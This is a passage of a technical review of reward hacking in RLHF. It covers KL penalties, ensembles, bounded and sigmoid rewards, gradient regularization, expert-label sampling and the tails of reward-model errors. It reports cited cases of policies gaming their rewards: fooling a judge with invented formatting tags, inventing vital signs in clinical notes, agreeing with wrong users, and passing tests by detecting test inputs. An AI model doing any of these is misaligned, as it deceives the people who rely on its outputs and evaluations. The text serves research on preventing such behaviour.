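u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over all comparisons, with z⁺ for the preferred response and z⁻ for the other, and λ here is the strength of the prior. Suppose λ = 1, 99 comparisons are between responses that differ by one unit in one feature, and none are between responses that differ in a second feature. A response with one unit of the well-tested feature then has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1, and a response with one unit of the untested feature has an uncertainty of 1. No penalty based on π/π0 can make this distinction. The uncertainty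 also shrinks as labels accumulate.

The full formula gives each comparison a weight of σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function. Comparisons with a predictable outcome therefore count for little, as Liu, Shi and Sun also note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting the weights to save computation. The weights never exceed 1/4, so omitting them understates the uncertainty by a factor of two or more where data are plentiful, unless developers rescale the result. Liu, Shi and Sun add that the classical theory of such intervals was developed for a fixed set of items, whereas in RLHF the model keeps generating new responses.

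*RewardUQ* compares this design with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network. The tests used reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three sets of human or AI preferences. Methods scored higher for being confident when right and lower for being confident when wrong. The Bayesian design scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and larger models were more overconfident. None of the tests trained a policy, so they don't show whether the estimates stay reliable under optimisation.

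A weighted sum can also give wrong predictions with low uncertainty far from its data. Suppose labellers slightly prefer longer summaries, and the comparisons put the value of length at 1 point per unit, give or take 0.05. For a summary 20 units longer than usual, the Bayesian design predicts 20 extra points with an uncertainty of only 1. It can't represent the possibility that people like slightly longer summaries but dislike very long ones, because it assumes that reward changes linearly with length. More comparisons of ordinary summaries would reduce the uncertainty further.

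*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a similar penalty but replaces H with the covariance of the features that the fine-tuned reference model produces. A response therefore loses reward when its features are unusual for that model, even where an ensemble would agree about the response. Like KL, the penalty measures distance from the reference model's outputs, not from the labels. But it measures that distance better than KL does, because it counts changes in features that the reward model uses and ignores changes that affect only the wording.

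### Does the estimate rise with the error?

All these methods subtract a multiple of an uncertainty u(y) from the score U(y). If the reward error on a response is never more than c · u(y), then U(y) − c · u(y) is never more than the true reward, so any policy's average penalized score is at most its average true reward. For the trained policy, the error bound only needs to hold on average over that policy's responses, but good calibration on π0's responses or on a benchmark does not establish this.

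In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces the weight of a reward when the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when annotators do. Singha explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward error is bounded by an increasing function of both kinds of disagreement. The method relies on explicit uncertainty alone, with no penalty towards a reference policy. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated walking robots, with simulated annotators. They show that discounting works when disagreement marks the errors, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement does not mark errors reliably in language models.

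Hahami and colleagues likewise say that their formula is only as good as the distribution put into it. They trace part of the difficulty to the labels, because a single recorded choice looks the same whether 51% or 99% of people would make it. They recommend collecting degrees of confidence and training the reward model with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

Even a better-calibrated uncertainty estimate would miss some errors, and optimisation favours responses that exploit them. If the earlier one-in-a-thousand trick that scores 5 came in many variants, an ensemble might catch 99% of them and mark their scores down to 0. The rest would have a combined probability of one in 100,000 under π0. At β = 0.5, they would make up 18% of the trained policy's responses, compared with 96% for all variants without the ensemble. At β = 1, their share would be 0.15%. At β = 0.25, it would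 be above 99.9%, so the ensemble would give essentially no protection.

The example may explain why Coste and colleagues also needed a small KL penalty. An ensemble makes the remaining exploits rarer, and a KL penalty makes rare responses harder to reach. If the ensemble catches 99% of the variants, the policy can withstand an additional β log 100, or 4.6β, points of error before the exploit takes over. When β is zero, there is no additional margin, and a single uncaught variant is enough for the exploit to take over.

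## Repairing or bounding the reward instead of restraining the policy

A KL penalty slows a policy's movement towards good and bad responses alike, and an ensemble doesn't fix errors that all its members share. Correcting the reward avoids both problems when it works. If training on a few labels lowered the reward for the one-in-a-thousand trick from 5 to 0, the trick would stay at one response in a thousand however small β was, and developers could relax the penalty. But the errors are hard to find, so some researchers instead limit how much any error can add to the reward, or steer training away from responses that the reward model probably scores wrongly.

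### Limits on the score

A reward with a fixed minimum and maximum cannot be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues name bounding the reward as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. These bounds have to apply to each response's score, because squashing only the average reward leads to the failure they describe. Researchers who train agents on Atari games already clip each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1.

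Clipping can create a new error when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its designers clipped its profits. Suppose a strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 200 on the other day. It loses about 1 per day on average, but with daily profits clipped to between −1 and 1, its average reward is 0.98, close to the maximum.

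The protection a bound gives also depends on β. With scores between 0 and 1, an exploit can become at most 2.7 times as common relative to other responses at β = 1, but at β = 0.02 a one-point lead is still enough for a very rare exploit to make up most of the policy's output.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare several ways of transforming the reward model's score. They conclude that the reward should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off, because high scores are more prone to hacking. Their method replaces the score U(y) with σ(U(y) − U(y′)), where y′ is a response from the reference policy, and averages this over ten reference responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the probability that a labeller would prefer the new response to a reference response. Outscoring the reference response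 by 50 points instead of 5 adds less than 0.01 to the reward, so the policy gains little from extreme scores.

Gemma2-2B, a small language model, was trained with PPO and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005). Another language model then compared Gemma2-2B's answers from before and after reinforcement learning, adjusting for length.

| Reward used in training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
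| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Fu and colleagues' sigmoid | 70.8% |

The clipping limits followed the average score, so they rose with the policy's scores instead of acting as a fixed cap. In a separate test, a fixed cap improved the win rate, as did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1. Part of the sigmoid's benefit may also come from a stronger KL penalty, because near the reference scores the sigmoid shrinks score differences fourfold, which has the same effect as raising β from 0.005 to 0.02.

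Fu and colleagues give another explanation for why the sigmoid helps, one that has little to do with reward errors. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has no critic. It also did little to raise the best win rate reached during training, but mainly kept the win rate high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

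Bounded rewards can still be wrong. In an experiment in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored the completeness of clinical notes from 0 to 1. In one consultation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The note contained five invented readings, including a blood pressure of 120/80 and a heart rate of 72, and the model gave it full marks. Limiting the score would not have helped, because the mistaken score was within the ordinary range.

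### Steering training towards flat regions

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and try to keep the policy where the reward is accurate. They argue that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp peak in the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy's weights causes a large drop in reward.

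Their argument has three steps. Penalising the size of the gradient biases training towards flat peaks. At a flat peak, under some assumptions, similar responses rarely receive very different scores. Finally, if the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error. They turn this last step into a bound. Suppose that the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most a, and let p be the probability that two of the policy's responses are similar but have proxy scores more than K apart. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

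2p · (σ(K) − σ(a))².

With a = 0.1, K = 2 and p = 10%, the excess is at least 0.025. (Guessing at random gives a total loss of 0.69.)

The bound shows that sharp regions contain errors, but it does not rule out errors in flat regions. A reward model that adds two points to every long answer is flat across long answers, and an ensemble would miss this error too. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but wrong regions, though they did not observe this. The theory also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise and a measure of distance between responses, which is hard to define for text.

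To compute the penalty, they let L be the training loss, which is minus the average proxy reward, and g its gradient at the current weights φ. They shift the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, to φ + εg, and compute the gradient g′ there on the same responses. They then restore the weights and update them using

g + γ(g′ − g)/ε

in place of g. The added term estimates how fast the gradient changes along its own direction, and subtracting it pushes the weights towards places where the gradient is smaller. In the mathematics experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g′, the gradient at the slightly worse weights. The extra work raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

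### Why resetting the reference policy might help

Ackermann and colleagues first tested their idea with reference resets, an existing technique that keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference policy with the current policy every few hundred steps. In theory, resetting only weakens the penalty. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π0(y) · exp(kU(y)/β), which is also the optimum for a single round with coefficient β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore match one long round at β = 0.06.

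The two reached similar proxy rewards in an experiment on Reddit summaries, but true reward, approximated by a larger reward model, was clearly higher with resets. No fixed β matched the resets, nor did a β lowered in step with them. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness. The gradient grew after each reset and shrank once the reward had levelled off, and as it shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses also fell. Each new round could then start from a region where the reward model was more accurate.

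Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and by 8 and 16 points for two other models. A fourth model, which already won 82.5% of comparisons, did not improve. These results count against the simple explanation that the KL penalty protects by keeping the policy near the labelled responses, because after a reset the penalty no longer measures distance from the policy that produced those responses.

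### Gradient regularization against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues then dropped the KL penalty and used gradient regularization alone. The table shows win rates for instruction following and test accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All the models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Task and reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
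|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
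| Mathematics, model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The judge in the last two rows was a small language model that was given the correct answer. Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool it with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. For the larger model, the KL penalty reduced this behavior and raised accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%, and gradient regularization added another 12 percentage points.

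The rule-based reward gave points for correct answers and for formatting, and the unpenalised 0.5-billion-parameter model focused too much on formatting. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns more generally that each component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

The comparison with KL is fairest for the instruction tasks, where Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each penalty. When they repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with three random seeds, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. But the same language model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so these tests could not reveal any bias of that model. In the mathematics experiments they did not tune β. On MATH, a harder set of problems, they did not test a KL penalty, and the scores were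 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without gradient regularization.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also constrained the gradient. They found that training runs with reward hacking changed direction much more than clean runs, and they restricted updates to a set of clean directions. This delayed the hacking on mathematics problems.

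### Choosing what experts should label

Repairing the reward requires knowing where it is wrong. *IR³* (2026) proposes separating a learned reward into a clean part and a part that drives hacking, then training on the clean part or subtracting the other. This works only if the separation is right. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask experts, and study which responses the experts should label when they have time for only a few.

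The obvious choice is a sample from π0, but a judge can be accurate on nearly all of π0's responses and badly wrong on rare ones that training then amplifies. Suppose developers draw the responses to be labelled from a distribution ρ and use the labels to correct the judge, which gives a repaired reward r. Let π_r be the optimal policy for r under a KL penalty, and π_V the optimal policy for the true reward V. Dandapanthula and colleagues measure the regret, which is how far π_r falls short of π_V in true reward minus the KL penalty, and prove that

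regret ≤ (C/2β) · Var_ρ(V − r).

The variance measures the error that remains in the repaired reward on responses from ρ, excluding any constant error, which does not affect the policy. C is the largest factor by which π_r, π_V or any policy on the path between them makes a response more common than it is under ρ. If ρ is π0 and the trained policy always uses the one-in-a-thousand trick, C is 1,000. If ρ produced the trick half the time, that policy would contribute a factor of only 2, and ten labels would almost certainly include the trick.

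Since nobody knows V in advance, they assume that V and r both lie in a "ball" around the judge's score U, the set of rewards whose difference from U has standard deviation at most M and range at most S. For each response, they find the highest probability it gets from the optimal policy for any reward in the ball. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to one gives the envelope, which has the smallest worst-case C of any distribution.

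Sampling from the envelope starts with training a policy π_U against the uncorrected judge. If π_U gives a response probability s, the envelope gives it a probability proportional to s · w(s), where

w(s) = 1/(s + (1 − s) · e^(−D/β)) and D = min(M/√(s(1 − s)), S).

The procedure draws responses from π_U and keeps the rarer ones more often, because the weight w falls as s rises. With a wide ball and only two answers, w is close to 1/s and the envelope gives each answer about half the probability. For long texts, a uniform distribution would consist almost entirely of gibberish, so S has to limit the weight.

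Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate the saving in labels for a stylised case with one good response and K bad ones that the judge overrates. The bad responses have a combined probability of e under π0, and each label corrects only its own response. Finding all the bad responses takes on the order of (K/e) · log K labels when sampling from π0. Sampling from the envelope takes on the order of K log K, which is the best any sampling distribution can do. With 100 bad responses and e at one in 1,000, about 1,540 envelope labels find all of them with 95% probability, whereas 71,000 labels from π0 would probably miss at least a dozen. Real judges can generalise from one label to similar responses, so both numbers could be far lower in practice.

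### Clinical notes and agreeable answers

In the clinical experiment, a four-billion-parameter model wrote notes from consultation transcripts. A stronger language model labelled just eight notes in place of the physicians, and another rewrote the judge's instructions to correct its disagreements with those labels. Invented vital signs were rare in π0's notes, so a sample from π0 revealed little about this error.

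After 128 training updates with labels from π0, the share of notes containing at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. With envelope labels, the share was 1.0% and quality was 0.658, so the envelope prevented the damage, but training hardly improved the notes. An earlier experiment with older models had a similar outcome, with severe fabrication in 17.4% of notes after labelling samples from π0 and 0.2% after envelope sampling.

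The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each of 58 trivia questions, a model chose between two answers after the user had suggested the wrong one, and the judge rewarded agreement. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first. Dandapanthula and colleagues then calculated the exact optimal policy at β = 0.25. With the uncorrected judge, this policy was wrong 37.7% of the time. After 256 labels, its error rate was still 33.5% if the labelled answers came from π0, but 2.1% if they came from the envelope. Labelling all 116 answers took 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from π0.

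### New labels in rounds

The usual way to correct a reward model is to repeat RLHF in rounds. Developers train a policy, ask labellers to compare its responses, retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, and train the policy again. Labelling samples from π_U amounts to one such round, and Dandapanthula and colleagues compare it with the envelope. The clinical figures here are for 64 updates.

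| Source of labelled responses | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes | Sycophantic errors after 256 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 29 of 192 | 0.589 | 33.5% |
| π_U | 1 of 192 | 0.680 | 4.8% |
| Envelope | 4 of 192 | 0.666 | 2.1% |

In the clinical task, ordinary relabelling did at least as well as the envelope. The two methods' selections overlapped on 17 of 24 notes, because Dandapanthula and colleagues had set S to keep about 80% of the draws from π_U. Most of the benefit came from examining the optimised policy's outputs, and little from the reweighting.

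The envelope has a clearer advantage when a judge makes several errors of different sizes. In a simulation with four bad responses overrated to different degrees, π_U concentrated on the most overrated one, so its samples revealed only that error. After 64 labels, regret was still above 3.4 with samples from π_U, but below 0.2 with the envelope. Repeated rounds would probably find the other errors one at a time, because the policy would move to another overrated response after each correction. Samples from π_U can also miss good responses that the judge underrates, because training moves the policy away from them.

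### What a repaired reward still depends on

Expert labels are expensive, and eight notes were enough in the clinical task partly because one obvious fault accounted for much of the damage. The labels also have to be right, because no sampling rule would expose the error if physicians preferred notes with invented but plausible numbers.

The assumption that the true reward lies in the ball is harder to defend, and Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers typically cannot verify it. They suggest setting M to roughly the typical size of the judge's error on π_U's responses, but that size is unknown until experts have labelled some of those responses. If the true reward lies outside the ball, the envelope may still be a sensible place to look for errors, but the argument that it is the best place no longer holds.

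Most of these methods also keep a KL penalty, with gradient regularization the exception. Fu and colleagues train with one, and the envelope's theory assumes one throughout. The regret bound grows as β shrinks, and the sycophancy experiment shows how much a partly repaired judge relies on the penalty. The table gives error rates after 64 labels.

| β | No labels | Labels from π0 | Labels from the envelope |
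|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.25 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 0.125 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

With so few labels, many of the judge's errors remain, and the policy exploits them more as the penalty weakens. The model trained with the partly repaired judge at β = 0.125 was wrong far more often than the model trained with the unrepaired judge at β = 0.25.

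## Are reward-model errors heavy-tailed in practice?

In theory, the KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, but this objection matters in practice only if real reward models make such errors. Published measurements of learned reward scores mostly suggest light tails. However, they don't extend beyond moderately rare responses, and most of them measure the score U rather than the error X. The newest measurements also suggest that wrong answers can get the highest scores even when every tail is light.

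### How to measure a tail

The simplest tool is a quantile plot, which plots the sorted scores against the values expected at each rank from a reference distribution. The plot is a straight line if the two distributions have the same shape. If the reference distribution is exponential, the curve bends downwards for a tail thinner than exponential and gets steeper without limit for a heavy tail.

The Hill estimator takes the k highest scores, divides each by the (k+1)th highest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power-law tail of 1/x^a, the result settles near 1/a, so the 1/t³ tail used earlier gives 0.33 at any threshold. A normal distribution gives about 0.13 for the top 1% of values and 0.06 for the top 0.01%, and the estimate keeps falling as the threshold rises. Researchers therefore check whether the estimate levels off at high thresholds, as it would for a power-law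 tail.

The estimator has two weaknesses here. Heavy tails thinner than a power law, such as exp(−√x), also give estimates that fall towards zero. And the estimate depends on where zero is. For a reward model that choice is arbitrary, because comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Adding 10 points to every value from the 1/t³ distribution lowers the estimate for the top 1% from 0.33 to 0.13, the same as for a normal distribution.

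Very heavy tails are easy to spot. In an illustration from *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), 10,000 draws from a normal distribution span less than 10 points, while 10,000 draws from a power law include values around 400. Milder cases are much harder to detect. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses the tail index, which is 1/a for a tail that falls as 1/xᵃ, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a distribution with a hard upper limit. When the index is near zero, estimating it from m values above a threshold gives a standard error of about 1/√m. The top 0.1% of a sample of 30,000 contains only 30 values, so the standard error is 0.18, which is too large to tell an exponential tail from a 1/x⁵ tail, whose index is 0.2. A sample of that size also has a 97% chance of missing a one-in-a-million exploit.

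Zhou shows how easily tail estimates can mislead, using a classifier that scored the toxicity of text from four language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Fits to the raw scores gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, even though the scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. After conversion to log-odds, the indices for the top 1% lay between −0.18 and 0. Two models also appeared to have different tails at one of five thresholds, but the estimates were not stable at nearby thresholds.

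### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored random sequences of 1,024 tokens. Starling also scored sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat generated, starting from five random tokens.

| Reward model | Text | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Close to normal |
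| Starling 7B | 30,000 random sequences | Heavier than normal, with an outlier; Hill estimate near 0.20 at the top but unstable |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 sequences from Llama | Close to normal, with a longer tail towards low scores; no Hill plateau |

The second row is ambiguous, since a steady Hill estimate of 0.20 would mean a heavy tail that decays as 1/x⁵. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the third row because Llama is a more realistic reference policy than a random string generator. They are right to do so, because the theorems concern the tail under the reference policy π0.

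Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for high scores directly. They adapted a method for attacking chatbots' safeguards, which repeatedly replaces tokens to raise a score, and ran it for 1,000 rounds against Starling. The best sequence scored 2.24, about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.026 points. (The paper prints Llama's average as +0.33, but this gain implies −0.33.) If scores are normally distributed, favouring Llama's own high-scoring responses would raise the average by about five standard deviations at the same KL divergence.

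So this sequence is no threat. Even at β = 0.02, a response that improbable would need a reward lead of about 27 points to dominate the optimal policy. But the search covered only part of the space, and it maximised only the score, so it did not favour exploits that Llama might plausibly write. It also returned individual strings, whereas a habit such as flattery covers a vast number of strings with a much larger combined probability. Both reward models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and 133 tokens is a short response.

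### From the score to the error

These tests measured U, not X. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed U strong evidence of a light-tailed X, because the exception, where X and V are both heavy-tailed but their sum is not, would be unusual. That exception could arise, however, if some responses with ordinary scores contain disastrous mistakes. Their error would be enormous because their true reward is so low, and no plot of U would reveal it. Training does not specifically reward such responses, but if they became slightly more common, the KL penalty could not guarantee a limit on the harm.

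*ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which measures the severity of mistakes made by 21 open language models, gives some reason to take this seriously. Among six of the models with the heaviest tails, a stretched exponential fit best for four, a truncated power law for one and a plain exponential for one. Four of those six fits used only 126 to 266 severe errors each, so the shapes are uncertain.

Tasks with checkable answers allow the error X to be measured directly. If true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, all wrong answers to a problem have the same true reward, so any spread in their scores is spread in the error. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) splits scores this way, using six reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language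 model.

They tested which distributions fitted the scores for one set of mathematics problems. The table shows how often three of these distributions passed a goodness-of-fit test on the scores that two of the reward models gave to wrong answers.

| Reward model | Normal | Student t (heavy-tailed) | Skewed normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, based on Llama 8B | 45% | 48% | 67% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen 1.7B | 23% | 27% | 43% |

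Allowing for heavy tails hardly improved the fit, but allowing for asymmetry improved it a good deal. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had their longer tail on the low side for all six reward models, which is the safer direction. However, these tests depend heavily on the middle of the distribution, so they are weak evidence about the most extreme scores.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, examined the upper tail of reward-model scores. They sampled 5,000 completions for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with a Skywork reward model. The bodies of the two score distributions were irregular, but the upper tails closely followed a normal curve. These are only two examples from one problem, and 5,000 samples reach only about 3.5 standard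 deviations above the mean.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) seems to conflict with these results. It computed Hill estimates for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But it first rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. This differs from having rare, enormous scores, which a bounded scale excludes.

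### How wrong answers win with light tails

Light tails are reassuring only if errors are also independent of quality, and newer data give reason to doubt that they are. In 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the larger variance. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s is roughly μ + s√(2 log n). As n grows, the wrong answers' larger spread outweighs their lower mean, and a wrong answer eventually gets the top score.

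The same thing happens under a KL penalty. If a group of responses has normally distributed scores with mean μ and variance s², the exponential tilt multiplies the group's total probability by exp(μ/β + s²/(2β²)) before renormalising. For the smaller Skywork model on GSM8K, correct answers averaged 4.2 with a variance of 1.9, and wrong answers averaged 1.1 with a variance of 5.3. If both groups' scores are normal, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(3.1/β − 1.7/β²).

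| β | Factor applied to the odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000004 |

This calculation exaggerates the collapse, because the real scores had thinner upper tails than a normal distribution and the averages combine many problems. With the same reward model, best-of-n accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% with 32 samples to 37.3% with 8,192. On the subset of problems where reward hacking occurred, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. A larger spread of scores among wrong answers is enough to cause this fall, even without heavy tails.

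A heavy-tailed score is not always harmful. Yano and colleagues prove that if the scores of correct answers have the heavier upper tail, accuracy keeps improving as n grows. A plot of all the scores together cannot distinguish this case from the dangerous one, where incorrect answers have the heavier tail.

### Learned scores, judge scores and pass-or-fail checks

The evidence above is about learned scores with no fixed limit. Rewards taken directly from the world, such as a trading agent's profit, can also be unbounded, and Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are heavy-tailed. They worry more about the use of such rewards in future than about the reward models they tested, and measurements on chat and mathematics do not address that concern.

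Neither a judge that marks responses from 0 to 10 nor a rubric that awards a fixed number of points can produce a heavy-tailed score, but such graders can still overrate rare responses. In the stylised case that Dandapanthula and colleagues use to count labels, suppose that one in 1,000 of π0's outputs is bad, and that the judge correctly scores good outputs 0 but scores bad ones 1 instead of −1. The judge's mean squared error on π0's outputs is only 0.004, yet at β = 0.1 bad outputs make up 96% of what the optimal policy produces. Dandapanthula and colleagues credit earlier work with the point that a wrong reward does its harm in its high-scoring tail, where π0 supplies few examples. The harm in their example lies in that tail, although no error exceeds two points.

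Pass-or-fail checks, such as a program's tests, have the narrowest range of rewards. Suppose π0 solves a hard programming problem once in 10,000 attempts but passes the tests by a trick, such as detecting the test inputs, once in 1,000. Both kinds of output receive a reward of 1, so their ratio stays the same as under π0. With a weak penalty, nearly every output passes, and 91% of the passing outputs use the trick. The KL divergence from π0 is then only 6.8 nats.

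The theorem about heavy tails therefore does not apply to bounded rewards, but reward hacking can still occur. For these rewards, the important quantities are how often π0 produces a response that the check wrongly accepts and how often π0 produces a good response.

### What measurement would settle the question

A decisive test would measure the error on π0's highest-scoring responses, using a reward model and response lengths typical of current training. Developers could score five million responses automatically and have experts, or an exact checker, assess the top 500 (one in 10,000). Zhou's default minimum for fitting a tail is also 500. Developers should choose the thresholds in advance, check that the estimate is stable across them, and use the same scale as in training. They would also need to check a random sample of the other responses for disastrous ones with ordinary scores.

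To reach rarer responses, developers could label outputs from policies trained to several KL divergences from π0. They could compare each output's probability under the trained policy and π0 to see how much more common training has made it, and so work out how rare it is under π0. The labels would also let developers check the KL bound directly. For example, if a policy 10 nats from π0 had an average error more than 4.5 standard deviations above π0's, the errors could not be normally distributed.

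The same labels would show whether true quality rises or falls among the highest-scoring responses, which developers need to know even if the tails are light.

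## What the KL penalty does to true quality in training

When researchers can measure true reward during training, they can test the penalty directly, without knowing the tails of the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judges. True reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from π0. A KL penalty stopped that movement earlier but did not improve the true reward at any given divergence. Several developers have since weakened or dropped the penalty, for reasons that have little to do with reward errors.

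### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues treated a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The gain in gold reward depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence from π0:

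- best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The first formula returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL, and the second at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. Under the second formula, if gold reward peaked after 1,000 steps, the policy would be no better than π0 after about 2,700.

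Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments are used in place of true reward. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

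Larger proxies could be optimised against further before gold reward fell. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling to improve gold reward or to damage it, so a cap of 10 nats allows much more optimisation with best-of-n than with PPO. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised.

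### Why true reward can fall when tails are light

This is the fall that Kwa and colleagues could not reconcile with light tails unless errors depend on quality. A short calculation supports them. As β falls, the average true reward of the optimal penalised policy changes, per unit of 1/β, at the rate

Cov_π(V, U),

the covariance of true and proxy reward over that policy's own responses. If V and X are independent, this equals the variance of V, so true reward cannot fall, whatever the tails, as long as an optimal policy exists. A fall requires responses with larger errors to be worse, by enough to outweigh the variance of V.

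Policies trained by PPO without a penalty are not exact tilts, so the calculation applies to them only roughly. But Gao and colleagues also saw that independent normal noise could not explain their curves, which they attributed mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length without limit.

Suppose that length L has a standard normal distribution under π0, that the proxy reward is simply L, and that true reward is L − 0.1(L² − 1). The error is light-tailed, and on π0's responses the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with true reward. The tilt raises average length by √2 · d, which makes the average true reward

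√2 · d − 0.2 · d².

True reward here follows the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted. It peaks at a KL divergence of 12.5 nats from π0, where the gain over π0 is 2.5 points, and beyond 50 nats the policy is worse than π0. A penalty coefficient of β = 0.2 puts the policy at the peak. At β = 0.02, average true reward is −200.

### A penalty that acts like early stopping

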